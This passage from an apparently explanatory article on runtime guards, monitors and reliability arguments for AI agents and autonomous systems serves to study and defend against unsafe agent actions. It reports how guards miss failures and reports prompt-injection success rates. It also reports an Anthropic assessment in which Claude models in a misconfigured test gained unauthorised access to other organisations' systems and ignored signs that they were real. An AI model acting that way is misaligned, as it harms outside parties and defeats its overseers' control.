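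Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Of the 89 programs not flagged, 58 were in two categories where inspection showed that the programs did not contain the requested fault. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers also checked the 333 flagged programs by hand and allowed 58 of them to run because they were harmless.

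The household robot tests covered ten kinds of hazard, such as fire and electric shock. The rules reduced the share of hazardous tasks the agent completed from up to 79% in a category to zero. One rule, which covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases, stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto anything except objects on a list of things that may get wet. The rules also lowered the success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%.

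The third agent was Apollo, an existing self-driving system. It faced eight situations where it had previously broken traffic rules or failed to finish its journey. Rules adapted from earlier research corrected its behaviour in all eight.

These results show that rules work well against hazards that the rule writers know about. The coding agent's rule writers worked from descriptions of the same risks that the test contained.

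### Rules written by a model

Writing rules takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them from descriptions and, for two of the agents, examples of risky cases. The table compares the results:

| Agent | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Flagged 91% of programs, leaving out two categories | Stopped 87% of risky cases |
| Household robot | Stopped every hazardous task | Stopped 96% or 71% of hazardous tasks, depending on the reading |
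| Driving | Corrected all 8 situations | Corrected 5 of 8 |

Wang and colleagues' figures for the robot are ambiguous. They describe 95.56% both as precision and as the share of risky cases stopped, but that share is normally called recall, which they give as 70.96%. The rules may therefore miss either about 4% of hazards or about 29%.

Some of the model's rules were too narrow. A rule to protect critical files covered only the files named in its examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. One banned the robot from pouring anything, which would stop it from watering a plant, and another made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. A person who understands the hazard could spot most of these mistakes by reading the rules, so model-written rules are more useful as drafts than as finished guards.

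### Checking with code or with another model

AgentSpec's conditions are usually ordinary code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. A language model can instead read the company's policy and judge each proposed call. This takes less preparation, and a model can assess things that are hard to express in code, such as whether an e-mail hints at an illness. But Doshi and colleagues warn that the model may miss a private detail or block a harmless message, and it provides no guarantee.

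He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, compared both approaches on 50 customer-service tasks for an airline. One rule, for example, was that the agent must check that a customer has not flown any part of a booking before cancelling it. All the agents used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the figures are averages over five runs:

| Guard | Tasks with no violation | Tasks completed with no violation | Violations per run |
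|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 35.2% | 30.6 |
| Model judge (NeMo Guardrails) | 74.0% | 37.6% | 21.2 |
| Coded rules (AgentSpec) | 91.2% | 48.0% | 4.4 |
| Coded rules and a checked plan (Soteria) | 100% | 50.8% | 0 |

The coded rules prevented far more violations than the model judge and helped the agent complete more tasks properly. However, the judge was at a disadvantage because it was the same small model as the agent and might misread the policy in the same ways. In a single run with the larger Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was much smaller, with no violations in 86% of tasks under AgentSpec and 82% under either the judge or no guard.

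Soteria's perfect score shows that the guard applied its rules correctly, because the test counted violations of those same rules. The test did not check whether the rules covered the whole policy. He and colleagues took a few hours to write and check the rules for each set of tasks, including 24 rules for the airline. While auditing the results, they found and fixed rules that were wrong or missing.

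Soteria also has the agent write a flowchart of its intended steps before calling any tool. A verification program checks the possible paths against the rules, and if a path cancels a booking without the required check, the agent has to revise the plan. This also helps with rules about what must happen later, such as notifying everyone after a meeting moves. Moving the meeting doesn't itself break the rule, so a guard that checks only the current call has nothing to block, but the verification program can reject a plan that omits the notice.

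The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call the agent makes. In a test with verified plans, 80% of tasks were free of violations without the monitor and 100% with it.

### Lost tasks, false alarms and delay

If an agent can't continue after a guard blocks an action, the guard will prevent useful work as well as harm. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a model-based verifier on airline and shop tasks with two small open models. The verifier intercepted non-compliant actions in up to 94% of conversations, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After an intervention, they completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost none of the harder shop tasks. The extra checks and retries made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

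The system also overrode the verifier after three rejected attempts in the same turn, carrying out the agent's last proposal to keep the conversation moving. A guard for irreversible actions would instead have to block the action and hand the task to a person.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, report a much smaller loss with coded rules. They ran five open models on tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. When the guard told the agent only that it had blocked the call, the share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When the guard also named the broken rule and gave a hint, the share was 70.9%, not significantly different from the unguarded result.

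The hints reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents were less likely to repeat the same forbidden call. They also increased the share of denied actions that an agent later carried out correctly, but only from 5.5% to 9.1%. Sankar and colleagues are also developing software that searches for a permitted version of a denied call. When they ran it afterwards on 252 denials caused by wrong values, it found a permitted version for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. For instance, it could redirect a refund to the customer's original payment method. Agents have not yet used these corrections in a live test.

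Guards can also help agents finish more tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small checks written in ordinary code increased both safety and task success by preventing the agent from making a wrong change it could not recover from. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that blocking individual unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes the task safely.

Monitoring rules that are not specific to a task can cause many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which such rules flagged about 70% of attacks but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 400 would be real. Doshi and colleagues point out that people get used to frequent warnings and stop paying attention, so asking the user to confirm each alarm would not work for long.

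Coded checks cause little delay. AgentSpec took 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate its conditions, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds to complete a task. Soteria's planning takes longer, typically half a second per turn with GPT-5.4-mini and about eight seconds in the slowest 1% of turns. An airline task cost about four times as much with Soteria as with AgentSpec. However, Soteria's monitor shortened the agent's typical step from about 2.5 seconds to one, because blocking mistakes early meant the agent didn't have to repair them.

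### Hazards that nobody listed

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, object that safety rules derived from STPA require designers to list the hazards in advance. This gets harder as an agent gains tools, because a hazard may arise from a combination of calls that are harmless on their own. The calendar agent's three tools allow nine pairs of successive calls. Thirty tools allow 900, not counting longer sequences or differences in what the calls contain.

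He and Yu propose treating the model's output as a request, which a separate system checks against company policy and the current state of the equipment. In their prototype for cloud computing, the policy check blocked 93% of unsafe requests. A second check, on whether a request matched the model's justification for it, rejected the other 7%. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. But someone still has to write the policy in advance, so checking requests against live data doesn't remove the need to foresee what could go wrong.

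A better answer is to deny every action that no rule permits. If someone connects a file-sharing tool to the calendar agent, a list of forbidden actions might omit the tool, and private events could leak through it. Under default denial, the agent cannot use the tool until someone grants permission, so the designers do not have to foresee the leak to prevent it. The robot's pouring rule worked the same way, protecting every object that was not on the list.

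LeanGuard denies tool calls by default. It allows a call only if at least one permission covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the guard has all the information it needs. If an order's status is missing, for example, the guard denies any call that depends on it. A customer's confirmation counts only for the exact action shown to the customer, and only once, so the agent cannot reuse approval for one exchange to make another. The guard also records each permitted call before the tool runs, so if the connection fails and the outcome is unknown, the agent cannot repeat a payment that may already have gone through.

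Sankar and colleagues tested how much default denial can limit harm, using a guard that let agents read a customer's records and public data but not change anything. The test included prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent act against its owner's wishes. Attacks placed directly in the request succeeded in 57.9% of cases without the guard and 5.9% with it. But the agents' success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changes.

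The loss depends on what the agent is for. In the telephone company's tasks, which rarely required changes, the ordinary success rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. An agent that changes bookings would need more permissions, and some attacks would probably succeed by using them. Sankar and colleagues therefore treat the protection measured under read-only access as an upper bound for such agents.

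Permissions must also be specific. A rule that lets an agent make payments, for example, has to limit the amount and the recipient. In a pilot described in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), offering agents fewer tools reduced the number of unsafe proposals, but only a coded check on each call reduced the number accepted to zero. In a separate test of the complete system on 12 tasks, the system still accepted an unsafe action in 12.5% to 25% of cases, some of which involved a larger amount than the user intended.

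Hazard analysis is still necessary under default denial. A calendar agent with permission to move meetings can move the wrong one, and its designers have to consider that hazard specifically. They have fewer actions to examine, though, because the guard blocks the rest.

Rules on tool calls cannot prevent harm caused by what the agent tells the user. In customer-service and travel tests where the harm was in the reply itself, attacks still succeeded in 30.2% of cases with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. Checking replies would require another kind of guard, probably a model that reads them.

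### A test environment that was not isolated

LeanGuard's guarantee assumes that every consequential action passes through the guard and that the guard receives accurate information about its surroundings. Engineers often rely on isolation to satisfy the first assumption, because an agent in a sealed computing environment cannot affect outside systems.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which this assumption was false. Anthropic's Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

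Anthropic also blames the models' behaviour. They tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and would take harmful actions to complete their task. But Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic detected the incidents much too late to limit the harm. It found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of past tests, and reported them on 30 July. It found the fourth, which dated from January, in August. A monitor could have checked the assumption directly. For example, a small program could try to reach a known outside address before each test and block the test if the connection succeeded. It would have to repeat the check during the test, since a configuration can change.

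Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now expects its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to monitor the model's actions and network traffic throughout. For its own tests, it has added a monitor that blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gains internet access or tries to leave the test environment.

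Anthropic also wants instructions to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if the configuration is wrong. The prohibition still applies in that case, but it works only if the model obeys, so the network still has to block the connection.

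## How far a guard can be trusted

After the four incidents, Anthropic stopped relying mainly on the isolation of its test environments and added a monitor. How much safety a second layer adds depends on how often it fails at the same time as the first. For an AI with a guard:

P(unhandled failure) = P(AI fails) × P(guard misses the failure, given that the AI has failed)

If the AI fails once in 1,000 uses and the guard misses 1% of those failures, an unhandled failure occurs once in 100,000 uses. But the 1% has to describe the failures that the AI really produces. An average over all conditions can be far too low, as in this illustrative case of a car's object detector:

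| Conditions | Uses | AI failures | Share the guard misses | Unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 970,000 | 100 | None | 0 |
| Fog | 30,000 | 900 | One in three | 300 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |

An engineer who tested this guard by inserting faults at random moments would measure a miss rate of 1%, because 3% of the faults would fall in fog and the guard would miss a third of those. But 90% of the AI's real failures happen in fog, so the guard misses 30% of them. The true rate of unhandled failures is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate the engineer would calculate from the 1% average.

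Testing the guard on real failures avoids this mistake but takes a long time. As with the re-read X-rays, engineers need about 300 failures without a miss by the guard to rule out a miss rate above 1%. An AI that fails once in 1,000 uses takes about 300,000 uses to produce that many failures, and an AI that fails less often takes more.

The same problem affects any two systems that back each other up. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain that when one system fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other system is more likely to fail too. The chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance, which measures how much their failure rates rise and fall together across inputs. In the example, the product is 0.00001 and the covariance is 0.00029, so nearly all the risk comes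 from the shared difficulty with fog. Engineers need the covariance to use this formula, but it is about as hard to measure as the failure rate of the whole system.

### A guard that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking how likely the guard is to have no design faults at all. Their argument grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that they contain no mistakes, so its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

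In this argument, a "perfect" guard is one that never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it is in use. Nobody can be certain that a guard is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the probability that it is not. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the guard is perfect, it handles every failure of the AI. An unhandled failure therefore requires that the AI fails and the guard is imperfect.
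2. Assume the worst about an imperfect guard, which is that it misses every failure of the AI.
3. Whether the guard is imperfect does not depend on the present input. Fog can make the AI more likely to fail, but it cannot put a fault into the guard's design.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, which gives P(unhandled failure) ≤ p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>.

Here p<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the AI fails on a given use, and p<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the guard is imperfect. If the AI fails once in 1,000 uses and the guard has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

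This bound is the same figure as in the first calculation, but here it is an average of two cases. There is a 99% chance that the guard handles every failure and a 1% chance that it handles none. If it handles none, unhandled failures would occur once in 1,000 uses in every vehicle with that guard. A manufacturer with a large fleet may want to know how bad that case could be, as well as the average.

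The argument also assumes that nothing can defeat the AI and the guard together. Littlewood and Rushby allow for such causes, which include a shared sensor and a mistaken safety requirement, by adding a term C:

P(unhandled failure) ≤ C + p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, p<sub>A</sub> is 1 in 1,000 and p<sub>B</sub> is 1 in 100, for a total of about 2 in 100,000. If p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. For the neural autopilot, C would have to include the chance that the position reports are wrong, since the network and the filter both use them.

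### Evidence that a guard is perfect

Littlewood and Rushby would estimate p<sub>B</sub> from the guard's simplicity, a precise specification of the critical properties, a formal proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. One failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the developers then have to replace the guard. Software can also generate a monitor directly from a formal property, as Collins did for parts of its taxiing guard. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p<sub>B</sub> between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but they concede that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities.

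A proof cannot show that the specification is right. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel while other tanks held plenty. The warning computer ignored a separate low-fuel alarm because its rules accepted that alarm only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby therefore want monitors to check the safety claims for the whole system, such as how much fuel each tank must hold, instead of the detailed requirements of each component.

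Engineers cannot use the argument to claim credit for a learned guard. SMIRK's autoencoder certainly makes some mistakes, so its p<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the bound is no lower than the failure rate of the detector alone. Such a guard may still reduce the risk, but engineers have to show this by measuring its misses.

Uncertainty about the two numbers can drastically weaken the bound. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) considers an assessor who is 95% sure that p<sub>A</sub> is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% sure that p<sub>B</sub> is below 1 in 100. Multiplying these limits gives 1 in 10 million. But the two 5% doubts may have the same cause, such as a suspicion that the developers misunderstood the task. In the worst case, the AI would then always fail and the guard would never help, so the assessor can claim only that the probability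 of an unhandled failure is below about 5%.

The assessor can get a much tighter bound by ruling out the highest values of p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>. If p<sub>A</sub> is certainly below 1 in 1,000 and p<sub>B</sub> is certainly below 1 in 10, the probability of an unhandled failure is at most 1 in 100,000. A weak limit that is certain can therefore be more useful than a stronger one that is only likely. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to "quasi-perfect" guards, which are so unlikely to fail that they are practically equivalent to perfect ones.

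### Guards that have to perceive their surroundings

A geofence guard needs only the aircraft's position, which conventional navigation can supply, whereas a car's guard has to know what is on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour guards because they see no way to establish very low failure rates for the AI itself. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about even. Supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing alone would take about a billion hours of tests, or around 115,000 years.

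For perception, though, Bloomfield and Rushby find both kinds of guard unsatisfactory. Engineers can assure a conventional emergency brake, but it acts late and hard, and it addresses only forward collisions, while one US study sorted accidents into 37 categories. A guard that uses AI to perceive the road could react earlier and more gently, but it would need assurance as much as the system it supervises. They argue that robustness research does not solve this, because it aims to stop small changes to an image from changing the network's answer, and a network can give the same wrong answer every time.

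Adding a second AI with different sensors and training data probably helps, but nobody can say by how much. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply two failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and claim 1 in 100 million, since some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They see no feasible way to show by testing that the failures are independent.

They propose a more modest use for the second AI, with a conventional guard behind it. Suppose the main AI sees an object ahead, takes it for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an unidentified obstacle at close range and stop the car abruptly. A second AI that treats every unidentified object as an obstacle could change lanes well before that. The safety claim depends only on the emergency brake, so if the second AI works less well than expected, the car stops abruptly more often but does not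 collide more often.

This still requires a conventional guard that covers the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, for example radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and cameras with speed control for motorways. The component that selects the guard would need assurance too, although they expect its task to be fairly simple.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, raise similar doubts about aircraft. If the guard has to meet the strictest level of assurance, current practice requires three things: the AI itself must meet a middle level, the guard must detect every dangerous failure of the AI in all operating conditions, and no failure of the AI may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think engineers can achieve the third by keeping the parts separate, but are unsure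 whether the first two are possible. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned. Mistakes on familiar-looking inputs are harder still to detect, because engineers cannot specify a monitor for failures they don't anticipate.

### NASA's recommendations for the guard

The preliminary recommendations that Brat and Pai wrote for NASA concern the guard itself. This table sets out five of the main ones, with illustrative failures of a car's guard:

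| Recommendation | What the designers must ensure | How a car's guard could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Complete hazard coverage | The monitors follow from the hazard analysis and work in all foreseeable conditions | No monitor covers vehicles approaching from the side |
| Correct monitors | The specification is right, the code implements it, and the inputs are valid | The minimum distance is the same at every speed |
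| Timely switching | The guard acts before the violation, and control does not flicker back and forth | The monitor waits for five bad readings when there is time for only three |
| A safe fallback | The fallback works from every state in which the guard may invoke it | Hard braking in an icy bend makes the car skid |
| No common cause of failure | Whatever disables the AI leaves the monitor and the fallback working | Low sun blinds the only camera |

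Coverage limits what the other four can achieve. If the AI fails once in 1,000 uses and 10% of those failures are of a kind that no monitor covers, one use in 10,000 will end in an unhandled failure, even if the monitors handle all the others flawlessly. A formal proof that each monitor works correctly would not reveal this gap.

The recommendation on the fallback is strict because the system keeps moving while the guard reacts. A fallback that works from the monitor's threshold may therefore fail from the state the system has reached by the time the fallback starts. Engineers have to find every state the system could reach before then, including unusual ones such as that of the driverless taxi with a person trapped underneath.

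Brat and Pai also want the hazard analysis to include dangers that the guard creates. If every unhandled failure in the fog example causes an accident, the guard reduces accidents per million uses from 1,000 to 300. If it also intervenes needlessly in 1% of the other uses, and one in 100 of those interventions causes an accident, it adds about 100, for a total of about 400. That is still a large improvement, but the same guard could do more harm than good on a more reliable AI. If the AI failed only 100 times per million uses, the guard would prevent 70 accidents and cause about 100.

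Brat and Pai require developers to assure the AI even when it has a guard, whereas ASTM F3269 allows guards for functions that have not gone through the traditional assurance process. They argue that the guard and the AI may interact in dangerous ways that nobody foresaw, and that a well-assured AI provides some protection if this happens. They expect the guard to be simpler than the system it supervises, which is the condition that Cofer questioned for learned components. Their recommendations contain no numerical limits, and they describe them as incomplete.

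### Learning from operation

A safety case rests on assumptions and estimates that engineers can test during operation. Collisions are too rare to show quickly whether a car is as safe as claimed, so engineers also track safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, used to test a supporting claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the critical claim is that a car will not hit pedestrians, and a supporting claim is that it keeps at least one metre away from them. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, contains extensive requirements for such indicators.

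Failure-free operation can also support a stronger claim if engineers already have good reason to trust the design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, a period without failures supports a forecast about ten times as long. For example, 10,000 hours of failure-free tests could justify 100,000 hours of use in the first year, and that year's experience could then justify wider use. Early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. The method suits a simple, well-analysed guard better than a learned component, for which the initial confidence is hard to justify. It also assumes that the future resembles the past, so a software update or a move to a new city can undermine the forecast.

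In dynamic assurance, engineers use operating data to recalculate the risk and check that it remains at the approved level. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* illustrates this with a taxiing aircraft whose guard disconnects the camera network when the runway markings are obscured. The guard works in 24 of 32 tests, so its estimated reliability is 75%. After release, the operators lengthen the delay before it disconnects the network, so that aircraft spend less time on the runway. In the next ten taxi operations, the guard fails four times by the original standard, which brings the combined record to 30 successes in 42 cases, or 71%.

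The four failures also suggest that obscured markings are more common than expected, so their estimated frequency rises from 5% to 6.7%. Together, the two changes raise the estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway by about half, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The risk is still categorised as "low", so the category alone does not show the increase.

The example probably understates the increase. It counts the other six operations as successes for the guard but assumes that the markings were obscured only four times. If the guard was needed only four times, it failed every time, and its estimated reliability should fall to 67%. If it was needed all ten times, the rate of obscured markings is much higher than 6.7%. An indicator for a guard therefore has to record both how often the guard was needed and how often it failed.

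If the operators then delay the emergency brake too, the estimated probability rises to 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original level. This exceeds the approved risk, even if no aircraft has left the runway yet. The paper calls this gradual loss of safety margins practical drift. Unlike the drift in hospital data, it comes from changes in how people run the system, and a long period without accidents can hide it.

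### Separate estimates for each situation

Combining all operating data into one reliability figure would hide a weakness in fog, just as the average miss rate did. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each. With no prior knowledge, the estimated success rate in a situation is:

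(successes + 1) / (observations + 2)

The uncertainty is 2 / (observations + 2), so it starts at 1 and shrinks as data accumulate. When the situation is uncertain, the system splits each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if the probability of rain is 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles, the estimates approached the true failure rates in all eight situations. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to a network that detects people in photographs of roads:

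| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images combined | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The combined figure is much more accurate for clear days than for fog, which it describes very badly. CUBICS can also weight each situation by how often it occurs to get an overall estimate. This gives the same 65.3% but about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for how little evidence there is for the rare situations and how uncertain their frequency is.

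Engineers could respond to the fog result by collecting more data or by keeping the system out of fog at those hours. Only 22 observations support the 25% estimate, but they are enough to cause concern. If the true detection rate were 65% and the observations were independent, the chance of detecting five or fewer people would be below 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weaker if many of the 22 people appeared in the same few images.

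Estimates for rare situations are also sensitive to mistakes in the records. If the system wrongly assigned 1% of the clear-day observations to fog, the estimate for fog would rise from 25% to about 50% and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03. Herd and colleagues conclude from their tests that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations, but here they would also make a wrong estimate look more certain.

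The same method could show that a guard misses a third of failures in fog, but only if someone knows which failures it missed. When the AI and the guard both miss a pedestrian, no alarm is recorded. The photographs in the experiment had labels showing where the people were, but operators of real cars would have to find missed failures by checking a sample of uneventful recordings or comparing them with data from another sensor.

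The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. CUBICS gives old and new observations equal weight, so its estimates can go out of date after the network changes. It also treats all missed people the same, although missing someone directly in front of the car is far more dangerous than missing someone in the distance.
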